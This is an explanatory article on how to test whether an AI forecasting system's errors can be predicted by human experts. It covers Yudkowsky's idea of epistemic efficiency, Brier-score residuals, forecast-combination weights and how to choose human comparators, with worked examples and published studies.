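# How to test whether an AI system is epistemically efficient relative to human experts

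## What it means for a system to be epistemically efficient relative to people

An AI system is epistemically efficient relative to a stated group of people, within a stated domain, if those people cannot systematically predict the errors in its estimates. The system may still be wrong, even badly wrong, but the group cannot tell beforehand in which direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the idea from the economics of financial markets and set it out on the wiki Arbital, mostly to help people reason about machines far more capable than any human. The idea also applies to more ordinary decisions, such as whether a hospital or bank that takes forecasts from an AI system should have its own experts keep adjusting them. That depends on whether the experts can see errors that remain in the forecasts.

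### The definition

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". For estimates, he means errors of directional bias, a tendency to be too high or too low that you could have predicted.

Whether a system is efficient depends on whom it is compared with. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a chess example. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is efficient relative to almost everyone who might play him, so if one of his moves looks like a blunder to you, you should look for what you missed. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program that beats him. Yudkowsky and Soares add that being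 somewhat better than a person is not enough, because a moderately stronger opponent will usually beat you but still make blunders that you correctly see as blunders. A claim of efficiency therefore needs to specify the comparator, which is the people the system is compared with and the tools, information, time and incentives they have.

A claim of epistemic efficiency also needs a carefully defined domain. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander compared AI forecasting systems with the best human forecasters. He thought they were too close to tell apart, but if forced to guess, he would put the AI systems very slightly ahead in finance and the humans very slightly ahead in everything else. He was comparing accuracy, not whether errors are predictable, but his comparison shows why "forecasting" is probably too broad a domain for a single claim.

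"Systematically" and "in advance" rule out luck and hindsight. Someone who correctly predicts one error may have guessed, and anyone can see which way a forecast missed once the outcome is known. A critic of the system must commit to a prediction before the outcome is known, using a method that keeps working on new cases.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but we should not expect it to overestimate by 10%, because it could follow the same reasoning that led us to expect the error and correct its estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with advanced aliens who visit Earth and estimate the hydrogen in the Sun. It would be silly to predict that the aliens will guess 10% low because they will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are. Their estimate will be off, perhaps by a lot, but we can't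 predict in which direction.

Yudkowsky states that this reasoning holds only if the system can always learn a model of the world at least as predictively accurate as the one that any human or human institution uses. If people sometimes considered a true hypothesis that the system did not, people would sometimes make better predictions. One can assume that a hypothetical superintelligence meets this condition, but it is uncertain whether a real system does.

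A system can also meet the definition without great intelligence. A forecast of 50% for a fair coin is efficient relative to everybody, since there is nothing further to know. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, similarly think that much of the error in forecasting geopolitical events is irreducible and that trained humans are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform these people. If they are right, a system could become efficient relative to the best human forecasters by reaching the same limit, without any superhuman ability.

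### The comparison with markets

The efficient-market hypothesis is an economic version of this idea. It holds that prices in well-traded markets reflect the information available to traders. Yudkowsky relies on a narrow form of it, about short-term prices of heavily traded assets. He writes that anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the stock prices of S&P 500 companies is mistaken, and he infers that any theory of the economy that implies predictable changes of that size is wrong. He wants people to be at least as sceptical of a human who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

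Prices become efficient because traders compete to profit from mispricing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoys *Super Mario Bros.* The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of it, the first fund to find out would have bought shares until the price rose, and the uncle would have been too late. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) sets out the conditions more explicitly: firms pay very able people to look for mispricing and pay them more if they succeed, traders the firms employ soon learn whether they were right, thousands of independent traders can act without anyone's permission, and buying or selling to profit from a pricing error also reduces the error.

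The same book describes a case without this mechanism. The governing board of the Bank of Japan alone controlled Japan's money supply. Its members earned no bonus when the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted a policy mistake could neither fix it nor profit from it. Yudkowsky thought that a careful reader of economics blogs could reasonably conclude that the bank was wrong, rather than presume that the professionals knew better.

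An AI system looks more like the Bank of Japan than the stock market in this respect. Training removes errors where developers have outcomes to train on, but there are usually no rivals ready to profit from the remaining errors. The market analogy therefore shows what efficiency would look like, but it gives no reason to think that any given system is efficient.

An efficient market can still crash, though people often take a crash as proof that the market was inefficient. Campos Dias de Sousa and Howden (2015), in *The Efficient Market Conjecture*, point out that the efficient market hypothesis is a claim about the information prices contain, and that people often misread it as a claim that prices are correct. Suppose a share falls from $50 to $20 on bad news. With hindsight $50 was too much, but the market was inefficient only if traders could have worked out beforehand, from information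 they had, that the price was too high on average across the possible outcomes. Similarly, an AI system may give 3% to an event that then happens. If the system's probabilities are good, events it puts at 3% should happen about three times in a hundred, so a critic has to show that some method available beforehand would have picked out this event and others like it.

A run of successes can mislead in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky mentions people who make steady money selling options by some simple strategy. His suspicion is that the strategy carries a rare, large loss that has not come yet. (Yudkowsky and Soares regret the word "efficient" altogether and would have preferred "inexploitable prices". Even that name needs some care, since a price can be predictably wrong in a market where nobody is able to profit from the fact.)

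### Efficient choices, and systems that merely win

Yudkowsky pairs epistemic efficiency, which concerns estimates, with instrumental efficiency, which concerns choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. His nearest example is a modern chess program, which he says an ordinary player should treat as efficient. If the program makes a surprising move, either the move is very strong or the one the player expected was bad. An International Grandmaster with hours to think about the position need not defer so completely, because when Yudkowsky wrote, an apparent mistake by even a program far stronger than any human could still be a real one. The two properties also need different tests, because an estimate can usually be compared directly with the outcome, while showing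 that a choice was bad requires knowing what the alternative would have led to.

Chess also shows how large the gap between winning and efficiency can be. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* rates computer chess as superhuman by 2006, meaning that the machine always won. Only around 2016 did it come near the "efficient" level, where human advice adds nothing to the machine's play. By then, teams of a human and a program had started to lose to programs alone. These dates are rough, since they rest on little more than a web search and the page includes a request for a citation, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. A system can be strongly superhuman and still not be efficient if it has odd weak spots where a human master can see that its move is wrong.

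### Whether the threshold matters

Yudkowsky used the concept of efficiency to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. A large company's share price may be efficient, but Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that the company itself is not. Its shares often jump when it dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had long known to be a mistake. The traders could see the error but could not make money by correcting it, so it persisted.

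Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency. Being efficient relative to X roughly means being smarter than X in every way, and people who discuss AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. He thought that little changes when a system becomes smarter in every way rather than some, except how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. In his view, neither the safety problem nor economic value changes in kind at that point. He wrote that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. He also thought that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and said he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate in his own work, at least as a first step.

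Yudkowsky argued that the concept is still useful. He considered efficiency very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. The concept also provides a short reply to anyone who says that a powerful AI will do something foolish when a human can already see a better option, and it helps distinguish superintelligences from weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to group with them. He conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

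Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency relative to human civilisation as sufficient but not necessary for several abilities, such as anticipating any tactic that a human has thought of. A commenter on that page objects that many of the safety problems Yudkowsky describes are hard precisely for systems that are not yet efficient, especially in their predictions about human behaviour.

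Christiano's exception matters to anyone who wants to run a test, because an organisation deciding whether its experts should keep adjusting a system's forecasts needs to know whether people can still do anything useful. But his objection limits what the result implies, since a system that passes may be unsafe, and one that fails may be dangerous or worth a lot of money.

### The argument from self-correction

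A commenter on Arbital argues by contradiction that a superintelligence would have to be efficient at everything. If so, testing one would be pointless. The argument assumes that an AI would correct any bias it knew of, and that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in their own predictions. If humans could predict some error in a superintelligence's estimates, the superintelligence could predict it too. It would then know of a bias it had not corrected, which contradicts the first assumption.

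The claim about definitions has a source in *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky 2016), which defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, across all cognitive domains. Predicting one's own errors is presumably such a domain. But nobody can establish that an actual system is superintelligent in this sense without first finding out how well it does in each domain, including predicting its own errors.

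The proof also has a gap, because it needs the system to catch every error that humans catch, while "better than humans at predicting its errors" most naturally means better overall. A system could be better overall and still miss particular errors that humans catch, just as the strongly superhuman player with odd weak spots misses particular moves. This can happen simply because the humans have information that the system lacks. A nurse who saw the patient this morning might know that a risk estimate is too low, however well the system reasons from the chart.

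The assumption about correcting known biases looks safer, but people dispute it too. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, two participants argued over whether highly capable AI agents could remain overconfident. One thought the correction would take almost no effort, because an agent can lower the confidence it would otherwise have had on the fly, and even more easily with a scratchpad. The other expected the first agents capable of causing a catastrophe to notice their overconfidence, but doubted that they could fix it without damaging their other abilities so much that the fix left them worse off.

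The first participant seems to be right about uniform overconfidence, since a single adjustment to the final number can correct it without changing anything else. Narrower biases are harder to correct. The system or its developers must first find out which kinds of question it gets wrong and by how much, which requires resolved outcomes for those kinds of question. If nobody has collected them, the developers won't know there is a bias to correct, but a specialist who remembers years of cases may well notice one. The self-correction argument gives a fair reason to expect crude, uniform errors to disappear as systems improve, but it doesn't show whether a particular system still makes narrower ones.

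### Forecasts, residuals and scores

For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is the probability *p* that the system gives to "yes", and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The residual, *y* − *p*, is positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high. The Brier score is the mean of the squared residuals over a set of questions, and lower is better. A system is calibrated if the events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities.

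Suppose a system gives a 70% probability to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. The system is perfectly calibrated on these events. The residual is +0.3 for the 700 events that happened and −0.7 for the 300 that did not, so the mean residual is zero. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Now suppose that before anyone knew the outcomes, a group of experts had sorted the questions into 500 where they thought 70% was too low and 500 where they thought it was too high.

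| Experts' view of the 70% forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Mean residual | Brier score at 70% | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 500 | 400 | +0.1 | 0.17 | 0.16 (forecast moved to 80%) |
| Too high | 500 | 300 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 (forecast moved to 60%) |
| All questions | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The system is calibrated but not efficient relative to these experts, because part of each residual was exploitable error, meaning error the experts could have predicted beforehand. Correcting for it lowers the Brier score by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 correction to each forecast. In general, the most that human judgments can lower a system's Brier score, when combined with its forecasts in the best way, is the average of the squared mean residuals that could be predicted from the judgments and the forecast together. If every one of those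 means is zero, human advice adds nothing. Being unable to predict the errors is therefore equivalent to being unable to improve the forecasts, at least under this scoring rule. The gain can look small even when the experts move every forecast by ten percentage points in the right direction on average, as they did here, where the score improved by about a twentieth.

Predicting the direction of an error means predicting the mean residual, which is easy to confuse with predicting the more likely sign. If a system correctly gives an event a 90% probability, anyone can predict a positive residual and be right nine times out of ten. But the residual is +0.1 in those nine cases and −0.9 in the tenth, so its mean is zero.

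### Why no test can prove efficiency

A system is efficient if no method available to the comparator predicts a nonzero mean residual on any class of questions in the domain. One method that predicts the residuals, and keeps doing so on questions it was not built on, refutes a claim of efficiency. Failing to find such a method does not prove the claim, because the experts who took part may have tried the wrong idea, had too little time, or been the wrong experts.

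A failed search can set a bound on how much the experts' sorting could have improved the forecasts. Suppose the experts had sorted the questions into two groups whose mean residuals both lay, allowing for chance, within 0.02 of zero. Using that sorting to correct the forecasts could then have lowered the Brier score by at most 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. For many purposes, a bound that small would justify leaving the forecasts alone. The result is about those experts and the questions and conditions they worked with, and how far it generalizes depends on how hard they looked.

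Establishing a bound takes much more than a result that is not statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in most such contests. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. The bots have clearly closed much of the gap, but the contest does not show that they are efficient relative to the professionals, and a tie over many more questions wouldn't show it either. Two forecasters can have the same average score while each sees things that the other misses. If the professionals could have said beforehand which of the bots' forecasts were too high, the bots' errors were predictable.

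Analysts can look for such errors in four main ways. Experts can see the system's forecast and record, before the outcome, whether they think it is too high or too low. They can supply their own judgments, and an analyst can check whether combining these with the system's forecasts lowers the Brier score on new questions. They can edit or override the system's outputs during their normal work, and an analyst can compare the changed outputs with the originals. Or they can bet against the system's probabilities and see whether they make money over many bets.

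## Deciding which standard to test: greater accuracy or unpredictable error

An organisation considering replacing its experts' forecasts with those of an AI system needs to know which are more accurate. But the system's greater accuracy would not settle whether the experts should keep adjusting its forecasts. For example, one emergency-room risk score was more accurate than physicians, but the physicians' judgments still contained information that the score lacked.

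### Unpredictable error implies accuracy

Let A be the system's forecast, H the human's and Y the outcome. E[...] is an average over the domain, and E[Y | A, H] is the average outcome among questions on which the system and the human gave a particular pair of forecasts. If the human's forecast doesn't help predict the system's errors, then E[Y | A, H] = A. For example, among questions where the system forecast 70% and the human forecast 90%, the event happens 70% of the time. An efficient system must meet this condition, because otherwise the human could use their own forecast to predict the system's errors.

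A system that meets the condition is at least as accurate as the human in squared error:

E[(H − Y)²] = E[(H − A)²] + 2E[(H − A)(A − Y)] + E[(A − Y)²]

= E[(H − A)²] + E[(A − Y)²] ≥ E[(A − Y)²].

The middle term vanishes because, for any given pair of forecasts, H − A is a fixed number and A − Y averages zero.

A system can be more accurate than the experts and still not be efficient relative to them. In the earlier example, the system says 70% on all 1,000 questions. Suppose the experts say 100% on the 500 questions where they think 70% is too low, and 40% on the other 500. The events happen 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, so the experts adjust in the right direction but much too far. Their Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the system's 0.21. But anyone who knows that the experts overreact can move the system's forecasts ten points toward theirs and score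 0.20.

The proof also shows that if the system is efficient, the human's Brier score must exceed the system's by exactly E[(H − A)²], the mean squared gap between their forecasts. In the example, the gap is always 30 points, so the experts should have scored 0.09 worse than the system, but they scored only 0.03 worse.

If two forecasters have exactly the same expected Brier score but sometimes give different forecasts, neither is efficient relative to the other, because each could use the other's forecasts to improve its own.

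Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster who meets the stronger standard "cross-ideal", meaning that her forecast is the best possible given her own information and everyone else's. They show that two forecasters can each use their own information perfectly while only one of them is cross-ideal. They also define a version that conditions on the other forecasters' stated forecasts instead of their information. The difference matters for testing because a doctor who says 70% may have noticed something about the patient that the number does not convey. Even if her forecasts don't predict the system's errors, her notes might, so E[Y | A, H] = A is necessary for efficiency but not sufficient.

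Checking the condition directly takes an enormous number of cases. One test that Strähl and Ziegel describe sorts each forecaster's probabilities into five intervals, which gives 25 pairs of intervals, and requires the observed frequency to fall within the tested forecaster's interval for every pair that occurs. They simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and so should have passed. This forecaster passed 11% of the time with 10,000 outcomes and 85% of the time with a million. Some pairs rarely occur, and a few unlucky outcomes in one of them are enough to make the forecaster fail. Practical tests therefore usually check something simpler, such as whether giving the human's forecast any weight in an average with the system's improves accuracy.

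### Why a weak comparator makes the standard cheap

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a system forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. A visitor who knows nothing about the local weather cannot predict the system's errors. It rains on 30% of the days on which the visitor makes any given guess, so E[Y | A, H] = 0.3 = A and the system passes. It would pass against any comparator with no information about particular days.

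A much more accurate system can fail an efficiency test that a less accurate one passes, if it is compared with better experts. For example, a weather model with half the squared error of a constant forecast is not efficient relative to a meteorologist who knows that it underestimates fog in one valley. Test results can therefore rank two systems only if the comparator is the same, and even then passing may be little evidence of how useful the forecasts are. To guard against this, testers can also report how much better the system scores than a constant base rate. If the improvement is negligible, a finding that the system's errors are unpredictable mostly reflects the comparator or how unpredictable the domain is.

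### How much weight the human's forecast deserves

Forecasters have worked on a version of this problem since Bates and Granger's 1969 paper on combining pairs of forecasts. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let *a* be the spread (standard deviation) of the system's errors, *h* the spread of the human's and *r* the correlation between them. The average product of the two errors is then k = r × a × h. Give the human's forecast a weight of *w* and the system's the remaining 1 − w. The mean squared error of the combination is

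(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)k.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

w = (a² − k) / (a² + h² − 2k).

The human's weight is zero when k = a², or equivalently when r = a/h. So the human adds nothing when the correlation between the errors equals the ratio of the system's error spread to the human's.

Suppose the system's errors have a spread of 1 and the human's have a spread of 2, so the human's squared error is four times as large.

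| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Fall in squared error, compared with the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 20% |

The human's estimate is useful at any correlation except 0.5. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give a case that helps explain why: if one forecast is just the other plus unrelated noise, its best weight is zero. A human like that makes all of the system's errors and adds some of their own, and if the spread of errors is 1 for the system and 2 for the human, the correlation is exactly 0.5. At lower correlations the human avoids some of the system's errors, while at higher ones the human tends to exaggerate them. When the human exaggerates them, a human estimate above the system's suggests that the system's is probably already too high, so the best combination gives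 the human a negative weight. People who combine forecasts usually set negative weights to zero, but a test of efficiency should keep them, since an error that the human reliably exaggerates is still predictable.

An analyst can estimate the weight, *w*, as the slope from a regression of the system's residual, Y − A, on the disagreement, H − A. If either forecaster may be biased, the lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* recommend Granger and Ramanathan's method, which regresses the outcome on both forecasts with a constant term. For an efficient system, the constant should be 0, the coefficient on the system's forecast 1, and the coefficient on the human's forecast 0, apart from sampling error.

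But a weight of zero does not establish efficiency, because one weight for the whole domain can hide errors that cancel. For example, experts' disagreements with the system might be helpful on elections and equally misleading on the economy. The best weights might then be +0.3 for elections and −0.3 for the economy, which average to zero if the disagreements are equally large and common in both. If the mean squared disagreement is 0.04, using the two weights separately would lower the Brier score by 0.3² × 0.04 = 0.0036, while the single weight would not lower it.

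Estimated weights can also be far off, especially when the two forecasters are similar. If the AI's errors have a spread of 1 and the human's have a spread of 1.05, the best weight on the human is 26% when the errors have a correlation of 0.90, but −65% when the correlation is 0.98. A modest sample can't reliably distinguish those correlations, so a large weight estimated from one is poor evidence that the human knows something. The analyst needs to check that the weight improves forecasts on cases that weren't used to estimate it.

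A plain average of the system's and the human's forecasts avoids estimating weights, but it is a bad test of whether a weaker human adds anything. If the spread of errors is 1 for the system and 2 for the human, with a correlation of 0.3, the average has 55% more squared error than the system alone, even though the best weights would give the human about a tenth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research in which plain averages often beat estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that errors in estimating the weights can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little gain over equal ones, which may well be true when the forecasters are about equally good.

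*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament to predict which ventures would succeed, in which the AI was the stronger source. Combining the best human evaluator with the best language model gave no improvement over the model alone, and adding weaker evaluators to strong ones generally made the predictions worse. The combinations that did worse can't have used the best possible weights, because the weaker evaluator could have been given a weight of zero. The tournament is therefore some evidence that the human evaluators had little to add, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

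### Combination value

The combination value of the human's forecasts is how much the system's loss falls when someone combines the two in the best way. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive a formula for it under the Brier score that does not require unbiased forecasts. Let *D* be the mean squared disagreement, E[(H − A)²], and let *c* be the average product of the disagreement and the system's residual, E[(H − A)(Y − A)]. The best weight on the human's forecast is c/D, and

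combination value = c²/D.

Disagreements matter only if they point towards the outcome. If they are large but unrelated to the residuals, *D* is large and *c* is zero. For the experts who said 100% and 40%, *D* is 0.09 and *c* is 0.03, so they should get a third of the weight. Their combination value is 0.0009/0.09 = 0.01, which is the improvement from 0.21 to 0.20.

Expanding the squares shows that *c* = (D + the system's Brier score − the human's Brier score)/2. An analyst can therefore work out the combination value from just the two Brier scores and the mean squared disagreement. In the example, (0.09 + 0.21 − 0.24)/2 = 0.03, as before.

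Tiwari and colleagues contrast combination value with replacement advantage, the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores. They measured both on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question came with an external forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. Four language models forecast the same questions without seeing the external forecasts. The best single model had a 24.94% higher loss than the external forecasts, but combining the models with the external forecasts gave a loss 3.35% lower than that of the external forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The external forecasts were recalibrated on past outcomes before the comparison, so the improvement did not come only from correcting their calibration.

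This study tested whether an AI, the weaker source, could improve on forecasts that came mostly from people. Testing whether an AI system is epistemically efficient reverses these roles, though the algebra is the same. The study shows that a forecaster with a much higher loss can have something to add, but it doesn't show that human experts can add something to an AI system that beats them.

The gain was uneven. On Manifold, a market that uses play money, the Brier score fell by 0.0037, while on Polymarket, a larger market that uses real money, it fell by only 0.0004, which could have been chance. Across markets and crowds, the models' net weight was about 20% in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 3% in the quarter with the most. This is probably because a larger crowd's forecast already reflects most of the information a language model has, though Tiwari and colleagues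 note that the relationship is observational. Similarly, an expert might add less to a system built from many models and searches than to a single model.

In a further comparison, the models received the external forecast before giving their own. Their average accuracy improved, with the Brier score falling from 0.102 to 0.098, but their combination value fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The models had moved towards the external forecast, which made their forecasts more accurate but less useful as a second opinion, a loss that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

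There are reasons to be cautious about the 3.35% figure. The four models are small by current standards and could not search for information. They also made their forecasts after the events, so some leakage is possible, even though the questions postdated their training data by at least a month. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the estimated gain was similar (0.0023 against 0.0025), but the confidence interval included zero.

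Counting the cases that people get right and the system gets wrong can overstate what people could add. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that an AI ensemble judged 56 of 89 management research pitches correctly, while a majority vote of 48 experts judged 37 correctly. The experts were right on 13 of the pitches that the AI got wrong, so someone who always knew which side to trust would have got 69 right. But nobody knew beforehand which 13 they were, and the AI was right on 32 pitches that the experts got wrong. Siding with the experts in every disagreement would therefore have gained 13 correct judgments and lost 32. The 13 pitches are exploitable error only if something visible in advance, such as the topic or the experts' confidence, distinguishes them from the 32.

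### How correlated human and AI errors are

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between human and language-model errors. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

The ForecastBench figure deserves little trust. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. With a prompt to give "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, the model's squared error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. These results suggest that the forecasts were matched to the outcomes incorrectly, which would make the experts and the model appear wrong on the same questions. The figure for the survey experiments looks more plausible. There the humans were more accurate than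 the model, and adding its predictions to a calibrated version of the human predictions lowered the squared error by just under 3%.

Even a sound correlation is hard to interpret by itself. On yes-or-no questions, both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasters know quite different things. For example, if two people both say 50% for every coin toss, their errors have a correlation of 1. In the running example, the errors of the system and the overreacting experts have a correlation of 0.80, yet the experts should still get a third of the weight. That correlation should be compared with the ratio of the two error spreads, which is about 0.94 here.

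A few extreme questions can also inflate the correlation between errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.827 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. The correlation falls to between 0.64 and 0.67 with measures that give extreme questions less weight.

Language models seem to share many of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. The comparison is rough, since the correlation depends on the kind of question. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations of models included ones, such as Grok 4, whose forecasts were less like the others'. A tester looking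 for exploitable error should probably prefer experts who use different information or methods from the system's, even if they are somewhat less accurate. An expert who reads the same news as the system and reasons about it similarly will mostly repeat its mistakes.

Byun and Wilder's theory is about a person who must decide how to use an AI system's forecasts without knowing how well they track the truth. If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, and the person can assume that the AI is at least somewhat informative, some rule for using its forecasts is guaranteed to help. If the correlation is positive, this is guaranteed only if the AI is informative enough, and the person's own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share. But someone who knows how both sets of forecasts relate to the outcome can improve the combination using any information that only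 one of them contains, whatever the sign of the correlation.

A tester with enough resolved questions is close to that second position, because the outcomes show how the two forecasts relate to the truth. The tester may therefore still find exploitable error when the forecasts' errors are positively correlated. The correlation matters more to an expert who has to decide today whether to adjust a forecast in a field where few outcomes are known.

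A tester's findings in one field may not carry over to another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for combining human and model predictions on all but one topic, then tested them on the topic they had left out. For several topics in the survey experiments, this worked about as well as fitting the weights on the topic itself. For experiments on immigration attitudes, the squared error was about six times as large.

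## Choosing the human comparator

An AI system can be efficient relative to one group of people and not relative to another, so test designers have to decide whom to recruit and under what conditions they will work. Most published comparisons of AI and human forecasters measure accuracy rather than predictable error, but they show how much this decision can affect the result. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot, built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that took part in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. The bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd against them, which is below the middle.

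### Ordinary people, specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, gives 50 to a forecaster who says 50% to everything and 100 to one who is always certain and always right. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that standard language models average a little over 61, ordinary people 62.8, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. The best AI systems are well ahead of ordinary people and level with superforecasters.

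People qualify as superforecasters through a record of accurate forecasts, regardless of what they know about the subject, while specialists know the subject but may forecast it badly. Tetlock collected experts' economic and political predictions over many years and, in Harford's summary, concluded in his 2005 book that the predictions were barely better than chance.

That result is a stronger reason to prefer superforecasters in a contest of accuracy than to leave specialists out of an efficiency test. People who forecast badly can still know which way a system is wrong, as the overreacting experts in the earlier example did. A specialist may notice that a model has missed a change in hospital coding rules but not know whether the change should move the forecast by two percentage points or twenty. A superforecaster would probably estimate the size of the effect better but never think to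 check the coding rules, so a search for exploitable error should probably include both kinds of people.

The choice also depends on how the result will be used. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses should keep adjusting a risk score needs to test its own nurses. If superforecasters failed to improve the score, that would be weak evidence about them. A developer who wants to claim that no human can predict a system's errors needs to test the strongest people available, in several combinations.

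Labels are a poor guide to who took part in a study. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which used data from a Metaculus tournament, originally called the human forecasters "superforecasters". The paper changed the term to "expert forecasters" after its author learned that the original was a registered trademark of a company, Good Judgment.

### Why a crowd's median beats most of its members

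Harford gives 68.9 as the score of "the typical superforecaster", but 68.9 is the benchmark score of the superforecasters' median forecast. A typical member of a crowd usually does worse than the crowd's median forecast.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.117 |
| Ben | 70% | 90% | 50% | 0.117 |
| Carla | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.117 |
| Median | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.090 |

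On each event, one person does better than the median and one does worse. But each person is far off at some point and the median never is, so the median beats all of them over the three events. An AI system that forecast 68% every time would score 0.102, which is better than every person in the group but worse than the group's median.

If the crowd's forecast is the mean rather than the median, its Brier score exactly equals the members' average Brier score minus the average variance of their forecasts around the mean. The mean here is also 70% each time and the variance is 0.027, so the mean's Brier score is 0.117 − 0.027 = 0.090. The gain disappears if everybody gives the same forecast, so a crowd whose members all rely on the same news summary, or the same chatbot, will beat its members' average score by less. A median has no such guarantee, but it usually benefits for the same reason.

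The median is a demanding comparator for accuracy, but it can be a weak one for efficiency because it discards most of the information in the crowd's forecasts. If nine generalists put an event at 60% and a tenth person, who used to work at the agency concerned, puts it at 95%, the median is still 60%. If the tenth person is usually right on such questions, they may be able to predict errors in the system's forecasts that can't be predicted from the median.

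In the notation of the previous section, suppose a system's forecast A is right on average given every member's forecast: E[Y | A, H₁, ..., Hₙ] = A. Averaging over the other forecasts shows that A is also right on average given any single member's forecast, or given the median. But A can be right on average in each of these narrower senses without being right on average given all the forecasts together. A tester should therefore keep the individual forecasts and check whether they contain information that A misses, even if the main comparison uses the median.

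A system may be efficient relative to each person separately but not relative to all of them together. One analyst may know which supplier a company depends on, and another may know which supplier is about to fail. Neither can see that the system's forecast of the company's sales is too high until they talk.

### Picking the best human after seeing the scores

A tester who asks whether an AI is better than the best human, and identifies that person from the same questions used for the comparison, is partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten forecasters are equally skilled, and luck moves each one's average score up or down independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top scorer will finish about 4.6 points above their true level, and the tester should expect that advantage to disappear on new questions.

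A ranking of forecasters can be weak evidence of who is more skilled. In Metaculus's published results for its Spring 2026 contest between professional forecasters and bots, the top professional averaged 25.3 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9 to 31.7. Eight of the other nine professionals had averages inside that interval.

An efficiency test can produce false discoveries if the analyst selects experts and tests them on the same questions. If fifty experts know nothing about a system's errors and the analyst tests each of them at the 5% significance level, two or three will appear to predict the errors by chance. The analyst should pick the promising experts using one set of questions and test them on another.

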